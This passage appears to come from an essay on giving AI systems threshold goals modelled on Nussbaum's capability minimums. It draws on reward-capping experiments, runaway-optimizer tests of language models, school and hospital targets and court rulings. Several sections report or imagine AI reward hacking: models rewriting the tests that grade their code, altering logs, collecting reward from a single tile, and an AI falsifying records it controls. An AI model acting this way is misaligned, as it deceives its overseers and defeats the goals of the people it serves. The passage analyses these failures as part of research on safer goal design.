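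If the developer uses these utilities as the reward, the left-leaning answer gets a weight of 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 and the neutral one gets 0.1 × e² = 0.74. The model gives the neutral answer 23 per cent of the time, and the user's expected utility is 1.23. If the developer instead sets the reward at 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e³ = 2.01. The model then gives the neutral answer 69 per cent of the time, and the user's expected utility rises to 1.69.

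In this example, the gain comes entirely from stronger optimization. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the developer could get the same result by keeping the true utilities and cutting β to a third of its value. The drift also rises, from about 0.07 to 1.0. The shape of the reward matters when there are more than two answers and the reward has an upper limit.

Wang and colleagues cap the reward at B, because an unlimited reward would let the model drift without limit. They prove that the best reward between 0 and B gives B to every response whose true utility is above some threshold m, and 0 to every response below it. The threshold must equal the average utility that the model achieves when trained on this same reward.

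A case with three responses shows what this means for minimums. Suppose the base model gives a poor response (utility 0) 60 per cent of the time, a decent one (utility 2) 30 per cent of the time and an excellent one (utility 3) 10 per cent of the time. With β at 1 and B at 3, four possible rewards give these results:

| Reward for poor, decent and excellent | Average utility | Chance of at least a decent response |
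| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 2, 3 (the true utilities) | 2.17 | 88% |
| 0, 2, 2 (capped at 2) | 1.87 | 83% |
| 0, 0, 3 (the best by the theorem) | 2.28 | 79% |
| 0, 3, 3 (threshold at "decent") | 2.09 | 93% |

The theorem's reward gives nothing for a decent response, because its score of 2 is below the average of 2.28. Of the four rewards, it produces both the highest average and the largest number of poor responses. If people are entitled to a decent response, the last reward serves them best, although its average is lower.

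The theorem's threshold is a tool for maximizing the average, and it rises as the model improves, so the theorem doesn't support stopping at "good enough". With B at 6 instead of 3, the threshold would be 2.95, just below the best response available. A minimum based on what people are owed wouldn't rise just because a model had become better at exceeding it. The theorem does support an all-or-nothing reward for someone who values only passing the minimum. If a passing response has a utility of 1 and a failing one has 0, every passing response should get the full reward under the theorem.

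### Caps and gradual limits

A shortfall target works like a capped score. Wang and colleagues tested a cap on an 8-billion-parameter model that used a reward model to choose each token. They increased the strength of the reward, 1/β, from 0.5 to 2 and had GPT-4 compare 300 of the responses with the base model's.

Without a cap on the reward for each token, the average reward rose as the strength increased, but the win-tie rate fell below 40 per cent at high strengths. The model was earning higher scores with worse answers, an example of Goodhart's law. Caps of 5 and 2 lowered the scores but raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers at these strengths. With the cap at 2, reward hacking did not appear at any strength tested.

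This experiment is the most direct evidence from language models that a bounded score resists optimization better than an unbounded one. It covers one model, one dataset and four strengths, and the cap may have worked partly by keeping the model closer to its starting point. Wang and colleagues prove that limiting the reward also limits this drift. A developer could limit drift with a larger penalty instead, so the experiment doesn't show that capping is better than optimizing less.

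In another test, capping the reward removed most of the gain from one steering method but not from a second. The base model had an average reward of 2.95. The first method raised it to 3.10 with the ordinary reward, 2.96 with a capped one, and 3.37 with a smoothed version of the all-or-nothing reward. The second method reached 3.26 with the ordinary reward, 3.29 with the capped one, and 3.40 with the smoothed all-or-nothing one. Wang and colleagues explain that a cap erases the difference between excellent and acceptable answers, so the model treats them alike.

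That is a drawback for someone who wants the best possible answer, but a list of minimums is meant to ignore differences above the threshold. The averages also come from the same reward model that guided the answers. The experiment with increasing strengths showed that this kind of score can rise while answers get worse, so a small drop in it is weak evidence against capping.

Fu and colleagues (2025) recommend a more gradual limit for training with human feedback. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that work, a reward that resists hacking should have an upper bound, rise quickly at first and then level off. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), does this when the score x is above zero. It rises from 0.50 to 0.88 as x goes from 0 to 2, but by less than 0.02 as x goes from 4 to 6. An excellent answer still earns slightly more than a good one, but the model gains little by searching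 for an extreme score.

Wang and colleagues also used a sigmoid in practice. With a sharp threshold, a tiny change in the measured score can move the reward from zero to full, and when the limit B was high, this made the model's answers worse. A designer who wants to count people above a minimum would face the same problem during training and might need a smooth version of the count. But a smooth count gives some credit for people just below the minimum and some extra credit for lifting people further above it.

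### Keeping a quantity within a range

In all these experiments, a program outside the model applies the threshold or the reward. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) instead described a bounded goal to a model and let it act for 100 steps. They ran each task 10 times with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10 times with GPT-4o mini.

Their main tasks imitate homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady. The model must keep a quantity near a target of 100. At each step it can add units or do nothing, then the quantity randomly rises or falls, with a slight downward tendency. The model earns one point for each unit it adds. If the quantity is more than 10 away from the target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of that distance. It sees each reward and penalty separately, along with the full history of the run.

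Both models did well when there was only one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often managed both for a while and then started to increase one of them without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity near its target while the second ran away:

| Step | Units added to the second quantity | Its distance above the target | Penalty at that distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
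| 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | 33 | 330 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 | 3,090 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 | 10,380 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 | 109,840 |

By step 99, the model was earning 325 points for the units it added and losing more than 100,000 because the quantity was far too high. It behaved like a maximizer even though its goal was bounded. Goodhart's law doesn't explain this, because the rewards were accurate and the intended behaviour would have earned the most points.

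Another task has no upper target but rewards balance. The model divides up to 10 units per step between two totals, and each further unit on a total earns less than the last. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last 10 units earned about 0.9 points from the reward for growth, but would have earned about 6.3 if added to the smaller total. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that an explicit hint about balance helped a good deal, although some runs still failed, and that the models usually didn't recover once they had started to maximize.

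Nobody yet knows the cause. One suggestion is that a model starts to copy the pattern of its recent actions and pays less attention to the instructions. After 15, 20 and 25, for example, it might choose 30. Another suggestion is that training with simple sums of rewards teaches models to push one objective and neglect the rest. The copying explanation fits the steady increases in the table better, but it doesn't explain why the models did well with a single quantity. One version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours copying and leaves that question open.

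The design is a flawed test of purely bounded goals because the points for adding units have no upper limit, which gave the models something to maximize. This probably doesn't fully explain the results, since the models behaved well in the task with one quantity, where the same points were available. A version without those points would still be a cleaner test.

The evidence is also limited in scale. Pihlakas and Kuriakose inspected the logs by hand and don't report how often each failure occurred. Some runs succeeded from start to finish. Both models are small and date from 2024, and current models are far better at long tasks. The experiment shows that a language model can understand a bounded goal, pursue it correctly for dozens of steps and then abandon it, but not how common this is today.

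A simple program would have passed the homeostasis tasks by adding whatever was missing and otherwise doing nothing. This suggests keeping the threshold outside the model where possible, as SafeThink does, so that a separate program checks the level and determines when to stop. For most human capabilities, nobody could write such a program without first finding a way to measure them.

### From answers to actions

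SITAlign, SafeThink and the reward-shaping experiments can show how a threshold changes which of its possible answers a model gives. They reveal much less about a strong agent, partly because the search was small. SITAlign compared only ten tokens at a time, too few to reveal rare flaws in a score. The models also could not interfere with their own scores.

Agents that use tools can sometimes tamper with how they are graded. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases in which models rewrite the tests that grade their code or alter logs. It traces reward hacking partly to compression, meaning that a score gives the same number to behaviours that differ in important ways, and partly to strong optimization, which drives a model towards cases where the score misses such a difference. A threshold weakens the optimization but worsens the compression,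 because it gives every passing outcome the same score. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger in a capable agent.

Some of the necessary tools exist. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small worlds drawn in text. The models could see one reward, while a hidden score measured what the researchers wanted. In one world, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns reward for stepping on certain tiles. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile to collect the reward and stopped making progress round the track.

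A threshold on the visible reward probably wouldn't have fixed this. The agent could have reached a modest threshold by stepping back and forth, so it would have stopped sooner but still not completed a lap. Stopping sooner would matter a great deal if each extra step did damage.

Good scores can also mislead. In another world, the hidden score measures whether an agent lets people interrupt it. One model scored very well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. Similarly, a threshold agent might stop at the right moment for the wrong reason, and might not stop in a different setting.

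Çağatan and Zhao didn't test thresholds, but researchers could use their method to do so. They could tell one agent to maximize the visible reward and another to reach a fixed level of it, then compare the hidden scores as the agents become more capable. They would need to include worlds in which an agent can alter the measurement, build a helper that keeps running, or prevent people from switching it off, since those are the cases where theory gives the most reason to doubt that a threshold is enough.

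## What happened when public bodies set thresholds

Public bodies have long set thresholds for schools, hospitals and governments to meet. Unlike the language models in these experiments, the people trying to meet them could choose whom to help, reorganize their work and sometimes alter the records. Nobody designed these policies to compare a threshold with a continuous target of equal strength, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from who gained and who didn't.

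### Pupils near the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act became law in the United States in January 2002. It required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics and to publish the share who were proficient, meaning scoring at or above a pass mark that each state chose. Schools that kept missing the required share faced growing penalties. Because the target counted the pupils who reached the pass mark, teachers had a reason to care where each pupil stood relative to it.

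Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a pupil's score varies around her usual level with a standard deviation of 6. A teacher has enough spare time to raise one pupil's usual level by 3 points.

| Pupil's usual level | Rise in the chance of passing | Fall in the expected shortfall | Rise in the expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.2 percentage points | 3.0 | 3 |
| 57 | 19 percentage points | 1.8 | 3 |
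| 75 | 0.5 percentage points | 0.01 | 3 |

If the school wants the highest average score, it doesn't matter whom the teacher helps. If it wants the most passes, an hour with the pupil at 57 is worth about a hundred times as much as an hour with the pupil at 40. A shortfall target puts the weakest pupil first.

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for this pattern in Chicago. Illinois already had a state test, but it mattered much more to schools once the law was in place. They compared fifth-graders who took the test in 2002 with those who took it in 2001 and had similar third-grade scores. In both subjects, pupils in the middle of the range did noticeably better in 2002 than their counterparts a year earlier, but roughly the bottom fifth did not. The evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed.

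An earlier reform in Chicago, from 1996, set standards that differed between grades, which helps separate the effect of a standard from the possibility that weak pupils are simply harder to teach. Sixth-graders had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade, and their results suggest that the position of the standard influenced which pupils got the teachers' attention. Neal and Schanzenbach inferred this from test scores and did not observe lessons. Their 2002 results also come from the first months of the law.

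National results over a longer period were better. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared states that already had similar systems with states that had none before the law. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. Eighth-graders also improved in mathematics, particularly those in traditionally low-achieving groups, but the study found no sign of a gain in fourth-grade reading. So a target for how many pupils pass can help weak pupils compared with having no such target, even if it gives schools little reason to help them first.

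The law's final aim was as strict as Nussbaum's, since every pupil was supposed to be proficient by 2014. No school could have met that aim by neglecting its weakest pupils. But schools first had to meet lower targets in the early years, and they could do that while neglecting those pupils. An AI meant to bring everyone up to a minimum would have a similar incentive to neglect the people furthest below it if its designers judged its progress by yearly counts.

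### The four-hour limit in emergency departments

In 2004, England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced a limit on waits in emergency departments. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the target to 95 per cent. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospitals did badly.

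The rule combines two thresholds. Each patient must leave within the time limit, and each hospital must reach a required share of patients who do. A department with 300 patients a day could let six of them stay too long under the first version and 15 under the second. How long those patients stayed did not affect whether the hospital met the target. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to hurry a patient who had been there three hours and fifty minutes, whatever her condition, but twenty minutes later hurrying her could no longer improve the figures.

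Departures piled up just before the four-hour mark. Economists call this bunching, and *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) uses it to estimate the policy's effects. The basic method is to count the patients leaving at each point in time, fit a smooth curve to the times well away from four hours, and extend the curve through the gap to estimate when patients would have left without the limit. The excess of departures before the mark and the dip after it show how much staff sped things up. Similar comparisons give the effects on treatment and deaths.

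Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Mortality fell by 14 per cent, even though the limit may have overridden some doctors' medical judgement. Admission stops the clock, so they may have admitted patients they would otherwise have watched for another hour.

Extra treatment, rather than the time limit itself, could have caused the fall in deaths. Gruber and colleagues think shorter waits are the more likely cause, based on how the effects varied with crowding and the severity of patients' conditions. In their VoxEU column, they report that deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, and that groups with larger increases in admissions did not have larger falls in deaths. They add that these comparisons aren't causal. A later study of more than five million patients in England fits their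 explanation. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

That later finding also shows a weakness of the limit. The danger keeps growing after four hours, but a hospital that only wants to meet its target has no reason to hurry once a patient has waited longer than that. A penalty for each minute of waiting would still give it a reason. Such a penalty might have saved more lives than the limit did, or fewer if staff reorganized their work because they had a clear deadline. Gruber and colleagues compared the limit with an estimate of what would have happened without it, so their result doesn't show which policy would have saved more lives.

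### Gaming, and why it is hard to see

The four-hour limit was part of a wider system of targets. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe how the Department of Health in England combined about 50 kinds of target into a published star rating for each NHS organization. A few key targets had the most influence on the rating. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning.

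England's target regime did bring waiting times down. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, says waits in England fell "sharply and steadily" because managers concentrated on them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland neither published ratings to shame poor performers nor tied rewards and penalties to the results, and Bevan and Hood treat the difference as a natural experiment. But the experiment tests the targets, ratings, rewards and penalties together, and public shaming and the fear of dismissal might have worked just as well with a continuous measure.

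Bevan and Hood also report gaming. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside the hospital until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when their performance counted. Another target required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Many practices met it by refusing to book appointments any further ahead, even for patients who wanted to come the following week.

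They also expect what they call a threshold effect, in which staff who are doing better than the target can let their performance slip back towards it. An emergency department might keep a patient who could go home after two hours waiting until the third or fourth hour, and use the time on someone close to the limit. Bunching estimates could easily miss this, because they use patients well away from the limit to work out what would have happened without the limit.

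When a hospital reports that it has met its targets, Bevan and Hood argue, the government can't tell which of four things has happened:

1. Performance is good everywhere, including where nobody measures it.
2. Performance is good where it counts towards the target and unacceptably poor elsewhere.
3. The figures are accurate, but staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose.
4. The hospital missed the target and manipulated the data.

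The same list would apply to an AI that reported everyone had reached the minimum. More figures from the AI wouldn't help much, because any of the four things on the list could produce good figures. Someone would have to collect evidence that the AI didn't control, for example by asking patients how long they had waited.

### Measuring poverty with two cut-offs

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with researchers at the University of Oxford, is the closest equivalent in regular use to Nussbaum's list. It uses a method devised by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, which applies two cut-offs. The first determines whether a household is deprived in each of several respects. The second applies to the weighted sum of these deprivations and determines whether the household is poor.

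UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) lists ten indicators. The two for health (nutrition and child mortality) and the two for education (years of schooling and school attendance) have a weight of 1/6 each. The six for standard of living (electricity, sanitation, drinking water, housing, cooking fuel and assets) have a weight of 1/18 each. If the weights of a household's deprivations add up to a third or more, everyone in it counts as poor.

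One of UNDP's hypothetical households has five members, at least one of whom is undernourished. It has no electricity, adequate sanitation or safe water supply, and it cooks with a solid fuel such as wood or dung. Its score is:

1/6 + 4 × 1/18 = 7/18, or 38.9 per cent

The household is therefore poor. With electricity, its score would fall to exactly a third, and it would still count as poor. If it also got safe water, its score would fall to 27.8 per cent and all five members would no longer be counted as poor.

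UNDP's example has three more households. One has four members and a score of 22.2 per cent, so it isn't poor. The others have seven members and a score of 72.2 per cent, and four members and a score of 50 per cent. That makes 16 poor people out of 20. The headcount H is the share of people who are poor, and the intensity A is the average score among the poor. The index multiplies the two:

MPI = H × A = 0.80 × 0.563 = 0.450

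Suppose a government can afford electricity and safe water for one household. It could choose the household of five or the poorest household, which has seven members. Both lack electricity and safe water. The last column in this table shows what the index would be if any single deprivation were enough to count a household as poor.

| Who gets electricity and safe water | Share of people who are poor | MPI | MPI if any deprivation counts as poverty |
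| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 80% | 0.450 | 0.494 |
| The household of five | 55% | 0.353 | 0.467 |
| The poorest household | 80% | 0.411 | 0.456 |

Helping the poorest household doesn't change the headcount. It does lower the MPI somewhat, which is the main reason for including intensity. But helping the household of five lowers the MPI two and a half times as much, although fewer people benefit. Once that household's score is below a third, its remaining deprivations no longer count towards the index, even though one member is still undernourished.

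The MPI can improve even when the government takes from the poorest, as the count did in the three-person example. Suppose the government pays for safe water and sanitation for the household of five by letting the poorest household lose its sanitation and solid housing. The MPI falls from 0.450 to 0.392, although seven people lose two things each and only five gain two.

Lowering the second cut-off until any deprivation counts removes this flaw. The bonus for crossing the line disappears, helping the poorest household improves the index most, and taking from that household makes the index worse. But all 20 people in the example would then count as poor, which doesn't help a statistician trying to identify the people in acute poverty. An AI's goal doesn't have to single out that group, so its designer could use the lower cut-off.

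Even then, each indicator would keep its own cut-off, so treating a severely underweight child until she is only moderately underweight would not change the index. Alkire and Foster's method has versions that measure such gaps, but they need numerical data, and many of the MPI's indicators are yes-or-no questions.

The index also departs from Nussbaum in ways that an optimizer could exploit. It assesses households, whereas she insists on assessing each person. If one member has completed six years of schooling, nobody in the household is deprived on that indicator, so a woman who has never been to school counts as not deprived if her husband has completed six years. The score also lets one good make up for the lack of another. A household whose only deprivation is an undernourished child scores 16.7 per cent, which is below even the cutoff for UNDP's category of people vulnerable to poverty.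 The indicators also mostly record functionings instead of capabilities.

According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion (18.9 per cent) of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries it covers are poor, and just over half of the poor are children. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that, on a like-for-like basis, the number of poor people has risen by 51.5 million since the previous update. Population growth accounts for part of the increase. In Angola and Zambia, for example, the share of people who are poor fell while their number rose, so an agent told to reduce poverty there would have met a target to cut the share but missed a target to cut the number.

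The longer record is more encouraging. Of the 89 countries with data on trends, 33 have halved their MPI in less than 15 years. In Eswatini, the share of people in poverty fell from 38.7 to 8.0 per cent over 15 years. With a drop that large, many of the people who left poverty probably started well below the line. These figures don't show that the index caused the progress. No government loses its funding over a bad MPI, so we learn less from the index about how people behave under a threshold than we do from the school and hospital targets.

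It would also give an AI very slow feedback. Only 13 of the 108 countries had new survey results in the 2026 update. In the other 95, the reported number of poor people changed only because UNDP updated its population estimates. An agent that acted on these figures could do a lot of harm before the next survey recorded it.

### When a threshold works well

The four-hour limit on waiting had two advantages over the pass mark in schools. Every patient arrives with the full four hours remaining, so the target is within reach for most of them, whereas some pupils start years behind. Waiting also seems to be harmful in itself, so most ways of meeting the limit helped the patient. A test score, by contrast, is only a sign of what a pupil has learned, and a teacher can raise it by drilling pupils in the kinds of question that usually come up.

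These differences suggest which parts of a capability list suit a count target. If a region needs vaccinations, nearly everyone is the same distance from the threshold, and one course of injections gets a person across. An agent that wants the highest count then has little reason to favor anyone, except people who are easier to reach. In education and mobility, some people need a hundred times as much help as others, so a count target would direct help away from the people with the strongest claim to it. A shortfall target would be much safer there.

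### From staff to an AI

The incentive to help people near the line comes from counting how many cross it, so it applies to an AI as much as to a school. An AI might follow it more closely, because it could predict better who is about to cross. A teacher who isn't sure which pupils have no chance of passing has some reason to help all of them. In the example with the pass mark of 60, suppose better forecasts cut the uncertainty about each pupil's score from 6 points to 2. Helping the pupil at 57 would then raise her chance of passing by 43 percentage points instead of 19, and helping the pupil at 40 would add practically nothing.

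The evidence on staff motives applies less well to AI. Bevan and Hood divide staff into four types: "saints", who report their own failures; "honest triers", who neither volunteer nor hide their failures; "reactive gamers", who share the aims of the system but game it when they have reason to; and "rational maniacs", who reject those aims and manipulate the data. Their example of a saint is St George's hospital in London, which twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work itself. Many doctors also go on caring for patients who no longer affect the figures. The four-hour limit may have succeeded partly because people like this used it as a reason to fix delays and otherwise practised medicine as before. An AI that had only the target would have no reason to look after anyone the target left out.

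On the other hand, an AI has no salary or career to protect, and much of the gaming in hospitals presumably came from managers who feared losing theirs. An AI might also avoid what Bevan and Hood call the ratchet effect. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director would beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. An AI that cared about meeting future thresholds would have a similar reason to hold back if its designers raised them whenever it met them. A fixed minimum, based on what people are owed, removes that reason.

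The largest difference is probably that an AI would have more ways to meet a threshold. To falsify waiting times throughout a hospital, a manager needs nurses and clerks to go along with it, and any of them might tell a journalist. An AI that kept the records could change them without accomplices. It could also work through thousands of legal manoeuvres like the 48-hour booking rule, which avoided long waits simply by not letting patients book appointments too far ahead.

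## Where the thresholds should sit

The NHS could have chosen three hours or five instead of four, and Illinois could have set its pass mark a few points lower. Critics say much the same of the thresholds in theories of justice, including Nussbaum's. If no level is better justified than the levels just above and below it, an AI that works towards a minimum will treat similar people very differently because of an arbitrary number.

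### Four grounds for a line

Nussbaum bases the minimum on dignity, but dignity seldom implies a particular number of school years or litres of water. Other philosophers have proposed grounds that might help set the level more precisely.

Elizabeth Anderson bases the threshold on what people need to stand as equal citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egalitarianism explains that, on views like hers, it needn't matter that some people have more money than others, but it does matter if poverty shuts people out of the market or pushes them to its margins, because that brands them as inferior. The threshold is whatever people need to avoid that position, so it tends to rise as a society gets richer. Someone without a telephone could take a full part in public life in 1900 but would struggle to do so today.

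Harry Frankfurt, whose 1987 article shaped much of the later debate, proposed roughly that people have enough when they are content with what they have, or reasonably could be. Hiebert (2015), in *Is Sufficientarianism Sufficient?*, examines a later version by Robert Huseby, who requires only a reasonable chance of contentment and judges that by what would satisfy most people. Under this version, a man who can't be content without plovers' eggs and an antique clarinet has no special claim to them. But Hiebert also imagines a person whose skin breaks at the slightest touch and who can be content in bed only on the finest silk sheets. Because most people would be content with cotton, the test gives this person no claim to silk, although many of us would think they had one.

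Axelsen and Nielsen's *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* (2015) sets the threshold at the point where people are free from significant pressure against succeeding in central areas of life, such as health, education, social relations and politics. Each area has its own threshold. In some areas, having enough means having nearly as much as everyone else, because falling behind others can reduce what a person is able to do.

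Axelsen and Nielsen compare two imaginary societies with equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has enough in every central area. In Squandaria, many people lack health, education or respect, but they make up the lost welfare by counting leaves of grass, for which the country has excellent facilities. A theory based on contentment implies that the two societies are doing equally well, which they find implausible.

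The four grounds differ most when applied to people who have adapted to deprivation. A woman who never went to school and doesn't mind may have enough by the contentment test but too little by the other three. A designer who settles on one ground still has to choose a level, such as how well someone must be able to read to be an equal citizen.

### Whether any point is special

The philosopher Richard Arneson doubts that there is a right level for a threshold. Most capabilities come in degrees. Reading speed, for example, can rise from 40 words a minute to 41 and so on up to fluency, with each step helping about as much as the one before. Nothing marks one step as the point where people have enough, yet a threshold makes that step count for far more than the steps next to it.

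*What Do 'Humans' Need?* (Davies, 2023) describes two ways to answer the question of where a threshold should sit. One is to accept that the line is somewhat arbitrary and argue that we need one anyway. A country needs some voting age, for example, even if people are no wiser on their eighteenth birthday than they were the day before. The other is to find a point where a small step makes a large moral difference. An obstacle that a person can only just manage may be almost the same size as one that overwhelms her, but the difference matters a great deal to her life.

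Freedom from duress relies on this second answer. But Axelsen and Nielsen also describe this freedom as having a sufficient probability of success, and probability is another smooth scale. If a child with a 70 per cent chance of finishing school has enough, it is hard to see why a child with a 69 per cent chance doesn't.

Some philosophers use several thresholds so that no single one carries all the moral weight. Hiebert discusses three that Yitzhak Benbaji proposed: having the capacities that make someone a person, being free from pain, and living in luxury. Hiebert replies that personhood may be a matter of degree, that a rich man could be miserable for years over a yacht he can't afford, and that no obvious point separates being well off from living in luxury. *Defending Sufficientarianism* (2017) revises freedom from duress by splitting it into two bundles of thresholds, one for basic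 needs and one for people's fundamental interests in a social setting. This allows some priority between the bundles, which helps an agent decide what to do first, but each additional threshold needs its own defence.

For an AI, the harm an arbitrary threshold does depends on how the goal scores crossing it. Suppose the threshold in the earlier example, with three people at 4, 9 and 15, moves from 10 to 11. Under a count target, raising the second person from 9 to 10 adds one to the score if the threshold is 10 and nothing if it is 11. Under a target of minimizing the sum of squared shortfalls, giving one unit to the person at 4 reduces the sum by 11 at the old threshold and 13 at the new one, while giving it to the person at 9 reduces the sum by 1 and 3. The agent helps the person at 4 first either way, so the exact threshold mainly affects when it stops.

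Hiebert concludes that sufficientarianism fails as a theory because no principled threshold is available, but still thinks thresholds help policymakers by giving them measurable targets. The designer of an AI goal is in much the same position. A stopping point can be useful even if it isn't the only morally defensible one, as long as small errors in placing it don't have large effects.

### People who cannot reach the line

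Davies argues that only very low thresholds, such as having enough oxygen to survive, are universal. A universal minimum might seem less arbitrary because it would rest on something all human beings need, but higher thresholds usually depend on autonomy or the ability to plan a life. Many people with cognitive disabilities have that ability, but some with severe disabilities can't form long-term plans. They can still have good lives, with happiness and loving relationships, and Davies objects to any theory that implies otherwise.

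Nussbaum keeps the same list of capabilities and the same threshold for everyone. If a person can't exercise a capability herself, Nussbaum wants a guardian to exercise it on her behalf. She worries that a lower standard for people with disabilities would give societies an excuse to do less for them. Defenders of a single threshold often say that people who will never reach it should still get as close as possible. Davies asks why getting closer should help them. If autonomy matters because of what people can do once they have enough of it, a small step towards it may be worth little to someone who will never have enough. In *Nussbaum*, Stein objects on utilitarian grounds that Nussbaum's theory requires enormous spending on people who gain very little from it.

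An AI could make either mistake. Suppose the threshold for practical reason is 10, and a woman with a severe cognitive disability is at 2 and could reach 3 at most. Under a count target, she will never add to the score, so the agent ignores her. Under the sum of squared shortfalls, raising her to 3 improves the score by 15, while raising someone else from 8 to 10 improves it by only 4. The agent would therefore use up to almost four times as many resources to raise her by one unit as it would to raise the other person by two, whether or not this improved her life. Her remaining shortfall of 7 would stay in the score permanently, so the agent could never finish.

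A personal threshold of 3 would solve both problems, but someone has to judge that 3 is the most she can reach. An agent that made this judgement itself could finish sooner by underestimating her. People have made this mistake too. Many officials judged children with cognitive disabilities incapable of learning before court cases opened American public schools to them.

Davies suggests looking at how people experience their own lives, particularly whether they are content with their situation and whether they find it intolerable. A small change in circumstances can move someone across either threshold, and neither requires the ability to plan. Autonomy would remain a threshold for people capable of it. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, argues that Nussbaum's version of the capability approach excludes some people because it requires opportunities to perform specific functionings.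 Begon instead proposes capabilities to control areas of one's life.

A single threshold seems defensible for what institutions owe people, such as a place in school or protection from violence. It works much less well as a level of achievement that an agent must bring everyone up to. But setting a separate threshold for each person takes far more judgement, and an AI shouldn't make those judgements about the people whose outcomes it is scored on.

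### Two courts that refused to fix a number

According to *Nussbaum's political liberalism*, Nussbaum wants each nation to set its thresholds in line with its own history and traditions. Courts have had to work out how to do this when a constitution promises a minimum without giving a figure.

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to sufficient water. According to the Supreme Court of Appeal's *City of Johannesburg v L Mazibuko* (2009), residents of Phiri, a poor part of Soweto in Johannesburg, had an unlimited supply until 2004 and paid a flat charge based on an assumed use of 20 kilolitres a month per household. The city then introduced prepaid meters, which gave each plot 6 kilolitres a month for free and then shut off the water until residents bought more.

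Five residents sued, and the Constitutional Court's judgment in *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (O'Regan, 2009) sets out the facts. National regulations set the minimum at 25 litres per person per day or 6 kilolitres per household per month. The two amounts are equal for a household of eight in a 30-day month, but some of the stands held more than eight people. The table shows how much free water each person received if a stand's residents shared it equally, and how much more the stand would have needed to reach the levels the courts considered.

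| Resident who sued | People on the stand | Free litres per person per day | Extra litres a day to reach 25 each | To reach 42 each | To reach 50 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindiwe Mazibuko | 20 | 10 | 300 | 640 | 800 |
| Vusimuzi Paki | 11 | 18 | 75 | 262 | 350 |
| Jennifer Makoatsane | 9 | 22 | 25 | 178 | 250 |
| Grace Munyai | 6 | 33 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Sophia Malekutu | 3 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
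| All five | 49 | 20 | 400 | 1,132 | 1,500 |

The High Court ordered the city to provide 50 litres per person per day. The Supreme Court of Appeal decided that a dignified life required 42. Of the 49 people, 40 received less than 25 free litres, and 46 received less than 42. The choice between 42 and 50 litres did not change how many people fell short. Allocating water by stand instead of by person made a large difference, because people on Mazibuko's stand received 10 litres each and those on Malekutu's received 67.

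The Constitutional Court set aside both lower courts' orders and declined to name a figure. O'Regan gives two main reasons. First, the constitution requires the state to take reasonable steps towards fulfilling the right within its available resources, which doesn't entitle anyone to a fixed amount immediately. Second, elected bodies are better placed than courts to investigate needs and set targets, and they answer to voters for the result. The expert witnesses had given many different estimates of how much water was sufficient, which depends partly on how people get their water and what they use it for. A court can still reject a policy as unreasonable, for example if it does nothing for those in the most desperate need. ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others* reports that the Court found the city's policy reasonable, to the dismay of activists for social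 and economic rights.

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, also declined to fix a number but reached a very different result. Its *judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* (2010) concerned a basic benefit of 345 euros a month for a single adult, excluding housing and heating. The court held that human dignity, together with the constitution's commitment to a social welfare state, gives everyone a right to a minimum that covers physical existence and some participation in social, cultural and political life. The state must meet that minimum in full, but parliament sets the amount. Parliament has less freedom over what people need to survive than over what they need to take part in society.

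In *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book* (2010), the Bundesverfassungsgericht struck down a benefit of 345 euros because of how the government had calculated it. The court could not derive a figure from the constitution, so it could reject the amount as too low only if it was evidently insufficient, and the judges did not think it was. They accepted the government's starting point, which was the spending of the poorest fifth of single-person households, excluding those on social assistance. But the government had then made deductions for furs, tailor-made clothes and gliders without knowing whether these households bought any. It had also cut the amount for electricity by 15 per cent without evidence and left out education without giving a reason. Children under 14 got 60 per cent of the adult benefit, although nobody had worked out what children need, such as schoolbooks.

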